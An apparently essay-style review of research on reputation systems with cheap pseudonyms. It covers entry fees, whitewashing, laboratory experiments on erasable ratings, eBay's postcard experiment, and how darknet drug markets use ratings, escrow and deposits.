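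An explicit entry fee has the same effect. In Friedman and Resnick's game with 10 percent turnover, a fee worth 1.11 units is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat has a 90 percent chance of having to pay it again. If the community shares out the fees equally and everyone expects to stay equally long, players get back on average what they put in. However, people would then have a reason to stay on just to collect the payments, and those who expect a short stay would not recover their fee. The community could avoid both problems by giving the money to charity, but the fee would then be a real cost to everyone who joins.

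Differences in wealth make it seriously difficult to set a fee for new accounts. Friedman and Resnick imagine poor players, who feel a fee of F as a loss of F units, and rich players, who feel it as a hundredth of that. A lifetime of full cooperation is worth 10 units, so the poor stay out if the fee is above 10. Deterring the rich from cheating requires a loss of at least 1.11 units, which takes a fee of about 111. Any fee between 10 and 111 therefore excludes the poor without deterring the rich. At a fee of 50, for example, a rich player who cheats gains 1 unit and expects to lose only 0.45.

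A platform could try charging people different prices for new identities. In *Employing Trusted Computing for the forward pricing of pseudonyms in reputation systems*, Kuntze, Mähler and Schmidt argue that a uniform price deters entry and propose pseudonymous rating tickets at several prices. Their scheme hides the buyer from the rating site, but the authority that issues the tickets can still find out who the buyer is.

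A system can also combine fees with dues. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) recommends giving newcomers the highest starting reputation at which a new account is still worth less to a cheat than the trouble of getting it. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a fee of half a unit per account would cut the share of rounds with dues from 58 to 32 percent. In the model of *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011), starting newcomers at the top score gives the highest welfare but prevents whitewashing only in limited cases.

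An account may cost less than it appears to. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out that one resource, such as a phone number, can often support several accounts. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that estimating the cost of each account separately overstates it by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. If a designer believes an account costs 1.11 units, a cheat might be paying only 0.26.

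*Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) proposes making each account do fresh computing work in every period, so that running thousands of accounts at once takes a lot of computing. This does not solve the problem of whitewashing, in which a user abandons an account with a bad reputation and opens a new one. A whitewasher who uses one account at a time does no more of this recurring work than an honest user does.

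Honest users get their deposits back, but somebody must decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because fees require no such authority. Deposits also have to be large if enforcement is imperfect. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents, assumes that the system catches about 80 percent of cheating and confiscates a third of the cheater's deposit. To deter cheating, the deposit must then be about 3.8 times the gain from it. The bookseller, who could gain 20 units by cheating, would have to deposit about 75 to sell a book priced at 35.

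### Whitewashers in an evolving population

Friedman and Resnick ask which rules would be stable if everyone already followed them. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang ask whether cooperative habits survive when people copy whichever behavior earns the most. Their model includes whitewashers, who always cheat and change their names after every encounter.

Players who rely only on their own memory do badly. When new accounts are free, tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a new partner and then copies the partner's last move, loses to whitewashers, who defect and then return under a new name. Whitewashers can still invade if players cooperate with strangers only some of the time.

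Shared records improve cooperators' odds against whitewashers, who open new accounts to escape bad records. Feldman and Chuang add whitewashers to Nowak and Sigmund's helping game. In this version, "discriminators" help anyone whose last recorded act was to help, and they help strangers with probability p. Discriminators always beat whitewashers if p is 0, and never do if p is one half or more.

That figure of one half depends on how many players start with a good label. In the earlier example, giving costs 2 francs and brings the recipient 4. Suppose that every discriminator's record is visible and whitewashers are still rare. If all discriminators start with a good label, each nets 2 francs per pair of turns, while a whitewasher gets 4p, so discriminators do better if p is below one half. Feldman and Chuang assume that half of them start with a bad label. In this example those labels never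 clear, so the average discriminator nets only 1 franc and p has to be below one quarter. If helping costs less and all discriminators start with a good label, the limit can rise above one half.

Distrust also reduces the gains from cooperation much more here than in Friedman and Resnick's model. When some records are unknown and the whitewashers have gone, discriminators get only a share p of the possible gains, so at p = 1/4 they lose three quarters. This is because donors treat long-standing members whose records they do not know as strangers, and because refusing a stranger gives the donor a bad label under image scoring. In Friedman and Resnick's model, veterans can always recognise each other, and taking dues does not count against them.

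Instead of fixing the probability of cooperating with a stranger in advance, people could adjust it to experience. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) describes simulations of a file-sharing network in which 100 users served strangers in proportion to how much service recent strangers had provided. Always serving strangers failed completely. With shared records, adjusting to recent strangers' behavior worked as well as refusing all strangers, as long as turnover stayed below about 10 percent per transaction.

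This is consistent with the theorem, because the simulated users chose among a few fixed habits and gradually switched to the ones that seemed to earn more, so the results do not establish that the policy is an equilibrium. If strangers have been behaving well and users have become generous towards them, a veteran could still cheat once and return under a new name.

### Records that are missing or editable

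The public history in Friedman and Resnick's model is valuable even though anyone can abandon it. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies players who have no records but can stay with one partner for as long as both wish. Because a cheat can leave and find somebody else, each new partnership has to begin with a "hazing period" of lower payoffs. In the paper's example, full cooperation yields 8 per round, but the first two rounds yield only 4 and 5. A player who cheats after that gains 6 but loses 7 by repeating the first two rounds with a new partner.

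With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, very patient players would need to begin each partnership with two rounds of mutual cheating, losing 2 units each. Under a public record, a member loses about half a unit in a lifetime, because a newcomer who has paid dues need not pay them again to each new partner.

Communities may also demand longer hazing than they need. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, simulated populations that gradually adopt more successful strategies in this kind of game. Unless players were limited to very short plans, most populations did not settle on the shortest hazing that works, and longer hazing tended to win. The burden may also fall unequally on the two partners. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, give an example where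 the opening that sacrifices the least payoff gives one partner 5 and the other 50, before both earn 99 per round.

Friedman and Resnick also assume that a player who drops a bad record loses the good marks with it. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) instead lets players erase single marks, as when a restaurant bribes a customer to withdraw a bad review. Others see the remaining marks but not how many times the player has played. A player's prospects can then never get worse, because erasing the latest mark leaves the record as it was. Players cooperate only when a good mark would improve their prospects by enough. This can happen only a limited number of times, so a player who stays long enough cooperates in only a tiny fraction of interactions.

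Longer stays therefore have opposite effects in the two models. Welfare approaches 1 as players stay longer if they can only replace a whole account, but Pei proves that players who stay long enough almost never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they can erase single marks. With Friedman and Resnick's exact payoffs, where cheating gains 1 whatever the partner does, no length of stay produces cooperation in equilibria that survive small private differences in what players want.

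Pei finds some cooperation when lifespans are intermediate and cheating is more tempting against a cooperator than against another cheat. In that case, "juniors", who have never cooperated, cooperate with "seniors", who have cooperated at least once and now cheat everyone. If people live too long, seniors make up most of the population and mostly meet each other, so juniors gain too little from becoming seniors to make cooperating worthwhile.

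## What do people do in the laboratory when they can discard a bad score?

The newcomer dues in Friedman and Resnick's model deter cheating only if established members treat every newcomer harshly, and real people may be too kind or too hopeful to do that. Experimenters can test whether they are, because they know which "new" accounts belong to old players.

### Erasable ratings

In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014), 288 students in Bonn played a trust game for 20 rounds. The buyer and seller each began every round with 10 units. The buyer could send the seller any of their units, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the seller chose how much to return. If a buyer sent 10 and got back 15, the buyer's return was 50 percent. Students kept the same role throughout and changed partners after every round.

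In two of the three conditions, buyers had to rate each seller they sent money to as good, neutral or bad. The next buyer saw the seller's latest rating and rating totals. Ratings were permanent in one of these conditions. In the other, a seller could erase them for free at the start of any round and appear as a "new player". The third condition had no ratings.

Genuine newcomers also joined the market so that returning cheats could hide among them. Each session began with three buyers and three sellers, and one more buyer and one more seller joined in each of rounds 4, 8 and 13. Until they joined, the latecomers were paid to count letters in a text. Buyers knew that people would join, but not when or how many.

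| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyers' earnings per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' earnings per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

Erasable ratings reduced buyers' earnings, while sellers earned about the same in all three conditions. Buyers sent nothing in 15 percent of rounds when ratings were erasable, compared with 8 percent when they were permanent.

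The evidence for some of these differences is weak. Wibral's main tests treat each session as a single observation, which leaves eight per condition, and sessions varied widely. With erasable ratings, the average return ranged from a loss of 6 percent in one session to a gain of 81 percent in another. If erasing made no difference, gaps at least as large as those between permanent and erasable ratings would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time for amounts sent (p = 0.09) and 6 percent of the time for returns. A regression on individual decisions gives stronger evidence for the gap in returns (p = 0.02).

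The evidence that erasable ratings are better than none is weaker. The same session-level tests give p = 0.43 for the amounts sent and p = 0.14 for returns, although the regressions give p-values between 0.05 and 0.09 for returns. Permanent ratings are clearly better than none on both measures.

### Why buyers lost money on new sellers

After the first round, only 10 percent of the sellers labeled "new player" had just arrived, and the other 90 percent had erased their ratings. Buyers earned an average return of 40 percent from genuine newcomers and lost 10 percent on sellers who had erased their ratings. A buyer who couldn't tell them apart therefore lost about 5 percent on average. At these rates, buyers would have broken even if one "new" seller in five had been genuine. Sellers who kept their ratings gave buyers a return of 52 percent.

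Buyers were more cautious when ratings were erasable. They sent "new" sellers 4.88 units, compared with 7.38 when ratings were permanent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). But a buyer who cared only about money should have sent them nothing. The 4.88 units are close to the 5.16 that buyers sent to strangers in the market without ratings, where sellers were more honest on average than those with the "new" label. Wibral suggests that buyers may have been reluctant to treat a possible newcomer as badly as they could.

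This gave sellers an obvious time to start again. A seller with one more bad rating than good received 3.29 units on average, so erasing the record brought in about 1.6 units more, before tripling, and 86 percent of sellers in that position did so. Some sellers seem to have built up a good record to exploit it later. When an account lasted two to five rounds, buyers typically made a profit at first and a loss in the final round before the seller erased the ratings.

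As a result, cheating paid when sellers could erase their ratings. Sellers who collected more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 units per round, compared with 18.39 for those who collected more good than bad. When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned about the same. A seller who kept everything and erased the record every round would have earned even more, about 24.6 units, if buyers had continued to send 4.88.

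Many sellers chose not to do this. The sellers as a whole fell roughly into two groups, one that erased their ratings at most once and gave good returns, and another that erased them often and gave little back. Of the 34 sellers who received money in the last round, when a rating could no longer help them, 11 still gave the buyer a return of at least 50 percent, so some of the honesty in this market did not depend on ratings.

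### How much distrust would have been enough?

Wibral repeated the comparison between permanent and erasable records using Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels's book sale, with 48 students in each condition. This time, buyers saw what a seller had done in the past instead of ratings. With permanent records, buyers bought 81 percent of the time and sellers shipped 88 percent of what they sold. With erasable records, the figures were 67 and 69 percent. Buying in this game is worthwhile only if the seller is at least 70 percent likely to ship, so with erasable records it was slightly unprofitable on average.

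The payoffs of this game make it possible to work out how severe the dues had to be. A seller who always cheats and then erases the record gets 70 units when the buyer buys and 35 otherwise. A seller who always ships can never average more than 50. If buyers accept a share b of "new" sellers, serial cheating is certain to be unprofitable only if

35 + 35b ≤ 50,

so b can be at most 3/7, or about 43 percent. Buyers accepted 52 percent, down from 96 percent when records were permanent. At that rate, a serial cheat would average 53 units, more than even the most successful honest seller. Buyers had therefore moved most of the way towards adequate dues and stopped slightly short. The margin is small and the sample is too, so this is better evidence that buyers can get the level wrong than that they always will.

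Newcomers can also offer to pay dues, for example by giving an opening discount. *Building a reputation for trustworthiness* (Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2024) studied such discounts in a market where sellers could not replace their records. Without a discount, an honest sale gave each side 60 units, cheating gave the seller 80 and the buyer 20, and no sale gave each 40. With a discount, the buyer got 80 if the seller shipped and 40 if not, while the seller got 40 either way. The discount therefore removed the buyer's risk, the seller's temptation to cheat and the seller's profit.

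In the first of two experiments, fewer than one in ten sellers without a record offered a discount. They had little need to, because buyers accepted about 61 percent of such sellers without a discount. That trust was sensible in this market, since these sellers shipped 79 percent of the time and a buyer needed only a 50 percent chance of shipment to break even.

Among sellers without a record, the share offering a discount rose by 27 percentage points in the second experiment, in which each buyer chose between two sellers. Competition might therefore make newcomers offer discounts even if buyers are too trusting to demand them. If sellers could replace their records, a returning cheat who had to offer a discount would lose 20 units on that sale, exactly the amount gained by cheating. But Jiao and colleagues did not test this, and honest newcomers would lose the same 20 units.

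### A market for lemons

Wibral's sellers could only decide how much money to return. In *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups* (Yamagishi and Matsuda, 2003), Japanese students made goods, advertised them and set their own prices. About every 50 seconds, each player received 100 yen and chose how much of it to spend on making one item, with a minimum of 10 yen. The amount spent was the item's true quality, but the seller could advertise any quality. The experimenters paid the buyer 1.5 times the item's true quality.

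Suppose a seller spends 80 yen on an item and sells it for 110. The seller makes 30 yen, and the buyer, who gets an item worth 120, gains 10. If the seller spends only 10 yen but makes the same promises and charges the same price, the seller makes 100 and the buyer loses 95. Buyers who expect this will pay only what a bad item is worth. Economists call the result a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car.

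In the first experiment, two groups of seven students traded under three conditions. In one, buyers could not tell one seller's goods from another's. In another, each seller's goods carried a Japanese character that stayed the same throughout the session, so buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with themselves. Yamagishi and Matsuda call this character an "identity", but it did not show who the seller was, and nobody had checked the seller's name. In the third condition, goods carried no such character, but buyers rated sellers from −2 to +2, and a colour showed each seller's approximate total.

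In the second experiment, 34 other students, in five groups, each had a mark and a rating. They could discard both at any moment and get a new mark with a score of zero.

| What buyers could see | Could sellers discard it? | Average quality, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a mark nor ratings | – | 30 |
| A lasting mark, no ratings | No | 71 |
| Ratings, no mark | No | 71 |
| A mark and ratings | Yes | 44 |

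Without marks or ratings, average quality fell to 12 in the last five minutes, close to the minimum of 10. Either a lasting mark or permanent ratings prevented this collapse. In such a small group, buyers could learn enough from their own purchases for a mark alone to work as well as a shared score. That would be much harder in a large market, where a buyer may never meet the same seller again.

When sellers could discard their marks and ratings, they did so seven times on average in 45 minutes. They were split much as Wibral's sellers were, with 38 percent never changing their mark and nearly a quarter changing it more than ten times. The sellers who exaggerated quality most also changed their marks most often. The average seller earned 544 yen from making and selling goods, whereas Yamagishi and Matsuda estimate that a completely honest seller would have earned 117 yen.

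The figures in the table come from separate experiments with few groups. The students in the first experiment traded for a whole afternoon and went through all three conditions, while those in the second played a single session. No group had both a lasting mark and permanent ratings, which would have been the natural comparison for the last row. The statistical tests also count each student as an independent observation, but everyone in a group was reacting to the same market, so the comparison between 71 and 44 is in effect between two groups and five. Wibral's design avoids most of these problems. In both studies, discardable scores did worse than permanent ones, and that finding is more reliable than the size of the drop in either study.

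### Scores that only go up or only go down

Peter Kollock suggested that the harm from letting sellers discard a bad score depends on which way scores can move. If buyers can give only negative marks, a newcomer's score of zero is the best possible, so any seller with a bad mark gains by starting again. If buyers can give only positive marks, zero is the worst possible score, and a seller who starts again loses every mark earned so far. This discourages sellers from starting again only if buyers treat low scorers badly enough.

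Yamagishi and Matsuda tested the idea in their third experiment. In three groups (20 students in all), buyers could rate sellers 0, 1 or 2. In two other groups (12 students in all), buyers could rate them 0, −1 or −2. Sellers could again discard their marks and scores for free.

In the first five minutes, average quality was higher with negative ratings (55) than with positive ones (41). Under negative ratings, sellers with bad marks then began to replace their accounts, and quality fell. Under positive ratings, quality rose and reached 60 in the last five minutes, significantly higher than under negative ratings. Sellers changed accounts about ten times on average under negative ratings and fewer than twice under positive ones.

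Over the full 45 minutes, average quality was 48 with positive ratings and 39 with negative ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence in favor of positive ratings is therefore the trend over time, and the trend for negative ratings comes from only two groups.

The positive scale also doesn't lower a seller's score for cheating, a weakness that a short session may not expose. A seller with 40 points who sells a worthless item gets a 0 from the buyer and still has 40 points. A scale that also allows negative marks would lower the total, but the seller could then discard the lowered score. A platform with replaceable accounts could use both the total and the share of sales that earned a good rating, so that each act of cheating would count against an established seller.

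A good score was more profitable here than in the first experiment. With positive-only ratings, each extra point was associated with about 15 yen more profit from sales. With permanent two-sided ratings, sellers with better scores did not earn reliably more, even though average quality was higher. Yamagishi and Matsuda suggest that sellers with permanent ratings behaved well because they believed a bad score would hurt them, so few risked getting one. Jiao and colleagues offer a more general explanation for such small rewards. If a rating system keeps most dishonest sellers away, buyers risk little by dealing with somebody who has no record, so they have less reason to pay extra for a good record.

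### Charging people to hide

The other remedy that Friedman and Resnick considered is a fee. In the nearest laboratory test, *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei gave each of 236 students at the University of Michigan an identification number that served as a pseudonym. In four of the seven conditions, students chose in each round whether to show or hide this number. If a player hid it, the partner knew only that the player belonged to the group, and that round never entered the player's record.

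The students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a randomly chosen partner each round. After each round, there was a 95 percent chance of another. Two cooperators got 25 points each, two cheats got 10 each, and a lone cheat got 30 while the victim got 5. Each student played five games, with new group members every time.

Hiding was impossible in some conditions, free in others, and cost 2 points per round in the rest. The conditions also differed in whether players could see only how a partner had treated them, or everything that group members had done under their numbers. Kamei's *Endogenous Reputation Formation* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports how often players cooperated when they showed their numbers and when they hid them. The approximate cooperation rates below are calculated from those figures, how often players hid, and the differences between conditions.

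| What players could see | Numbers always shown | Free to hide | 2 points to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a partner had treated them personally | 61% | 29% | 62% |
| What everyone in the group had done | 75% | 56% | 75% |

Without numbers, the rate was about 31 percent. So free hiding eliminated the benefit of having numbers when players saw only their own past dealings, but about half of the benefit remained when the whole group could see each record.

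Players hid 30 to 40 percent of the time when hiding was free and about 3 percent of the time when it cost 2 points. Those who hid cooperated at most about one time in eight. The fee reduced hiding this much even though it was well below the 5 points that a player gains by cheating a cooperator. Full cooperation is a possible equilibrium in every condition, so standard theory alone does not predict such a large change. Kamei suggests that people find a free option especially tempting.

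The first round of each game suggests another reason. Where players could see the whole group's record and hiding was free, 97.5 percent of those who showed their numbers cooperated with a partner who did the same, and 68.5 percent cooperated with a partner who hid. Against a partner who showed a number, players who showed theirs and cooperated therefore averaged 24.5 points, while those who hid and cheated averaged 23.7. Where players saw only their own past dealings, the averages were 17.9 and 17.2. Partners' distrust had already made hiding slightly worse than cooperating openly, but by less than 1 point. As in Wibral's market, distrust of nameless partners was too weak to deter everyone, but here a 2-point fee for hiding made the difference clear enough to do so.

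Experience also reduced free hiding when the whole group could see players' records, to a little over 10 percent by the last two games. It stayed above 30 percent when players saw only their own past dealings. Players who hid their scores were more likely to start showing them after meeting a partner who showed theirs and cooperated, and this response was stronger when records were public.

Hiding a number differs from whitewashing because a player who hid could return to a good record in the next round, which a whitewasher cannot do. Partners in a group of four could also sometimes work out who was hiding, because everybody else had shown a number. This was possible in 39 percent of cases when records were public and hiding was free. There were only two sessions per condition, so differences between groups of students could account for some of the results.

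The most important difference between Kamei's experiment and an online platform is who pays. Kamei's experimenters assigned the numbers, so they could charge only the players who hid. A platform that cannot tell a returning member from a newcomer has to charge both for a new account.

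## Do scores sustain trade in markets where nobody is named?

Researchers who study real markets usually can't see which sellers cheated, as experimenters can, so they look at whether buyers pay more to sellers with a good record and buy from them more often. These comparisons can mislead, because a seller with a long record has often learned to write clear descriptions, answer questions promptly and stock better goods. Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having one eBay seller trade under several names.

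### The postcard experiment

The seller was John Swanson, a dealer in vintage postcards and one of the study's authors. His account had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under this account and the other under one of seven new ones. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and information. Swanson gave every buyer the same service.

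The established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 percent. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1 percent more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 19 percent. Buyers' own experience with Swanson may also explain some of the difference. Past customers who had left him feedback made up 17 percent of the bidders on the established account's lots and 11 percent of those on the new accounts' lots.

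In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and sold 35 more pairs of lots. The negative ratings had no detectable effect. Accounts with them sold 40 percent of their lots and accounts without them sold 46 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

Buyers had good reason to take negative ratings seriously. In an earlier set of eBay sales, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemishes received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of their sales, compared with 2.5 percent for sellers with one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers saw only the net score on the listing and never clicked through to the details. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu's work supports this explanation, since the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying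 it in 2003.

### What a price premium can show about honesty

Many observational studies also find a price premium for good records. Diekmann, Jann and colleagues (2014), in *Reputation formation and the evolution of cooperation in anonymous online markets*, analysed 14,627 mobile phone auctions and 339,517 DVD auctions in a market where most traders met only once, and found that better-rated sellers got higher prices. But results vary widely. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens, cited in *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025), found a positive effect overall, though in about 41 percent of the studies a good reputation had no effect on price or a negative one.

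Some of this variation may come from how researchers handle unsold goods. An item from an unknown seller often attracts no bids, and it enters the price data only if a buyer wants it unusually badly. Resnick and colleagues point out that a study of completed sales alone can therefore underestimate the premium. Studies can also overestimate it if more skilled sellers write better listings and researchers attribute the resulting higher prices to the sellers' better scores.

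Even an accurate premium measures what buyers expect, not how honest sellers are. Swanson was equally reliable under all eight names, so buyers who paid his established account more got no better service. But the premium gives a seller something to lose. Suppose a $15 lot of postcards would cost $10 to replace. A seller who takes the money and keeps the cards gains $10, but loses about $1.20 per sale if he then has to trade as a newcomer. Cheating would be unprofitable if he needed nine or more sales to regain the premium. He would probably need more, because the new accounts in the experiment collected up to 17 positive ratings without any sign of higher prices.

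However, a seller with 2,000 positive ratings would not have to start again after one complaint. The deterrent depends on how many buyers he could cheat before losing the premium, which the experiment did not measure. Resnick and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the premium is the right size to keep sellers honest. As in the laboratory markets, a small premium may also mean that most cheats have stayed away.

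### Illegal drug markets

An eBay seller who cheats may still worry about the police or a lawsuit, but online drug markets largely remove that threat. Buyers and sellers use pseudonyms and cryptocurrency, and connect through software such as Tor, which hides their location. The sites look much like eBay, with listings, ratings and written reviews, and the drugs arrive by post. A cheated buyer can't go to court, and has often had to give the seller a delivery address.

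These markets have nevertheless attracted a lot of trade. Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, estimate that sellers on AlphaBay alone took in about $219 million between the end of 2014 and May 2017. Some researchers think scores are the main reason for such trade. *Reputation in the Internet Black Market*, a study of 11 months of cannabis listings on Silk Road, concludes that reputation is a "sufficient self-enforcement mechanism" for trade.

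Several studies find that scores matter to buyers. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, found that sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold their drugs faster than sellers with bad ratings or none. They conclude that reputation can give anonymous people with doubtful intentions a real incentive to cooperate on a large scale, without law enforcement.

Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, studied something closer to an experiment. One of the two dominant drug markets disappeared unexpectedly, and sellers who re-entered the trade had to start again with a new rating. Their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average, and prices and ratings took about three months to recover. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that a good seller earns $1,650 more per week when buyers can tell that the seller is good. The sellers had not become less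 reliable, so this comparison, like Swanson's, separates the value of the record from the quality of the seller.

The most recent of these studies, by Holtkamp and his co-authors, found a more limited effect. They analysed 10,465 sales made by 82 sellers in 2017 and early 2018 on Silk Road 3.1, a later market under the same name. They compared each seller's prices over time and found that, on average, neither the share of five-star ratings nor the tone of written reviews had a significant effect on price.

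Ratings mattered for drugs whose quality is hard to check. A buyer can compare the markings and packaging of prescription pills with photographs, but can't tell by looking what heroin or cocaine contains. For non-prescription drugs, a ten-percentage-point rise in a seller's share of five-star ratings was associated with prices about 7 percent higher. Harsher criminal penalties for a drug did not clearly make ratings more important. The study covered only 82 sellers, most of them highly rated, so it could easily have missed a modest average effect. Still, its results suggest that buyers rely on a score mainly when they have no better way to judge what they are buying.

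### Which sellers last

A score could also help by driving bad sellers out. Cuevas and Christin tested this on eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. They treated a seller as gone when the account stopped receiving reviews, and compared sellers in the same revenue quartile. The table shows the change in a seller's risk of disappearing at any given time.

| Market | Average score one point higher (out of 5) | Same name on another market |
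|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | −50% | – |
| Pandora | −31% (not significant) | −15% (not significant) |
| Silk Road 2.0 | −49% | −41% |
| Agora | −39% | −33% |
| Evolution | −42% | −41% |
| AlphaBay | −33% | −32% |
| Hansa | −50% | −40% |
| Nemesis | −64% | +32% (not significant) |

Sellers with better scores lasted longer in every market, and the relationship was statistically significant in all but one. But this does not show that low scores drove sellers out. Sellers who plan to stay for years have more reason to treat buyers well, so that plan could lead to both a high score and a long career. Sellers also leave because they retire, get arrested or move to another market.

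Scores were much less useful for predicting who would disappear soon. The fifth of sellers with the lowest average scores mostly lasted almost as long as sellers picked at random. A model that also used sales and listings was better at identifying sellers who would be gone within three months. One likely reason scores predicted disappearances poorly is that a seller can take payment for a final batch of orders while still holding an excellent score, since buyers complain only once the parcels fail to arrive.

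Cuevas and Christin also tried to predict which quarter each seller would end up in, from richest to poorest. Leaving ratings out of the model reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while leaving out revenue reduced it by 16 points on average. Sellers who made money quickly usually went on to make the most. Buyers may still have relied on ratings, because early revenue may itself reflect them. The researchers also had to estimate revenue from reviews, so the revenue and rating measures overlap.

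Studies of existing sellers also suffer from survivor bias. A seller who cheats the first ten buyers and leaves contributes ten sales to the data, while an honest seller may contribute thousands. Researchers who study only active sellers miss most of the early cheats and may conclude that strangers are more trustworthy than they are. The high share of positive ratings makes this mistake easier. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports that 97.8 percent of 184,804 Silk Road ratings were positive, although ratings can also be inflated or bought.

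### Taking a record to the next market

Drug markets typically last about two years, according to *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'* (Booij, Verburgh and colleagues, 2021). If sellers' records disappeared with the market, those who expected it to close would have less reason to stay honest as the closure approached. Sellers can avoid this by taking their records to another market.

The simplest way for a seller to carry a reputation to a new market is to use the same name, but somebody else may register it first. Booij and colleagues describe a safer method based on PGP, a widely used encryption system. The seller uses the same public key as an identifier on every market, and can sign a message with the matching private key to show that an old account and a new one belong to the same person.

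Scores seem to sustain trade for sellers who have a record worth keeping. When Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay sellers moved between markets, mainly the successful, highly rated ones kept their identity, and their old record gave them an advantage over newcomers. Cuevas and Christin's table fits this pattern, since sellers whose names also appeared on another market usually lasted longer.

The option to move therefore makes honesty more valuable, because cheating on one market can hurt a seller's prospects on the next. But a cheat can still abandon a bad record. Sellers choose whether to reuse the key, so it can link two accounts only if the seller wants them linked. A new market that accepts transferred records still has to decide how to treat sellers who arrive without one.

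A lasting key also makes it easier for the police to connect a seller's activities. In 2017, Dutch police secretly took over the Hansa market before shutting it down. Many of the sellers who then joined Dream Market, the leading market at the time, started over and gave up the reputation they had built.

### What else protects the buyer

Drug markets do not rely on scores alone. AlphaBay, for example, offered escrow, in which the market holds the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms delivery. If the two sides disagreed, the market's staff decided who got the money. Sellers also put down a $300 deposit, which they could lose for cheating, and the operators could ban them.

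Escrow could keep sellers honest even without a score. In the book sale from the first section, a seller who ships ends with 50 units, while one who keeps both the book and the payment ends with 70. Suppose the payment is in escrow and the operator sometimes makes mistakes. The operator pays a cheating seller with probability m, and refunds the buyer of an honest seller with probability n. Cheating then brings the seller 35 + 35m on average and shipping brings 50 − 35n, so shipping is the better choice if

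m + n < 3/7,

or about 43 percent. Even a rather unreliable operator could therefore deter cheating on a single sale, with no record of past conduct at all.

The $300 deposit can outweigh the gain from cheating on a small order, and a cheat who loses it has to pay again to open another account, much like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model. It does little to deter a seller who can keep $5,000 from one large order.

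Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, tried to measure how escrow affected sales on AlphaBay. They studied 466,714 transactions from 30,459 listings, of which about 80 percent used escrow. The rest required buyers to pay in advance. They compared listings that the same seller posted at about the same time, which let them separate the effect of the payment method from that of the seller's general reputation.

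Listings with escrow sold about 5.4 fewer items each than those without it. The gap was wider for sellers with more positive reviews, which suggests that buyers saw less need for escrow when a seller had a good record. For offers worth more than about $1,100, escrow was associated with higher sales. This fits the first section's calculation, in which one very large order could tempt even a seller with a good score to cheat. High-value transactions were a small share of the total but brought in 44 percent of AlphaBay's revenue.

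Andrei and colleagues suggest that escrow may weaken trust between traders. Buyers who had paid in advance wrote more positive reviews and used words related to trust slightly more often. But people may pay in advance because they already trust the seller, which would produce the same difference in reviews. Sellers may also drop escrow on the products they expect to sell best, and comparing listings from the same seller does not rule this out. Higher prices do not seem to explain the result, because escrow listings were not significantly more expensive once the researchers allowed for differences between the offers.

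The listings without escrow are the closest thing here to a test of scores alone, and they show that many buyers will pay a well-rated stranger in advance for a small order. But these sellers had also put down a deposit and could be banned, and many had regular customers. Andrei and colleagues estimate that repeat purchases made up 15 to 34 percent of AlphaBay's trade, and the figure was 57 percent in Holtkamp and colleagues' data from Silk Road 3.1.

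Regular buyers can punish a cheating seller without any public record by going elsewhere. Holtkamp and colleagues cite research by Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten, and by Duxbury and Haynie, which found that reputation matters most to first-time buyers and stops having an effect once a buyer and seller have a relationship. Scores may therefore help mainly at the start, when strangers are choosing whom to try, while personal experience sustains much of the later trade.

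Goanta and Hopman (2020), in *Crypto communities as legal orders*, describe Silk Road as a community with elaborate rules and ways of enforcing them, but Zajácz (2022), in *Silk Road*, argues that the market's norms were too weak to control the conduct that anonymity made possible. Either way, *Reputation in the Internet Black Market* goes too far in calling reputation sufficient. Strangers have traded on a large scale in drug markets without courts or verified names, but they have relied on escrow, deposits, staff and repeat custom as well as scores.

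### Cashing in a good name

A seller with a good score can also steal more. In an exit scam, a seller with an excellent record keeps taking orders but stops shipping, then disappears once the complaints arrive. The scam requires buyers to pay in advance, which they are most willing to do when the seller has a high score.

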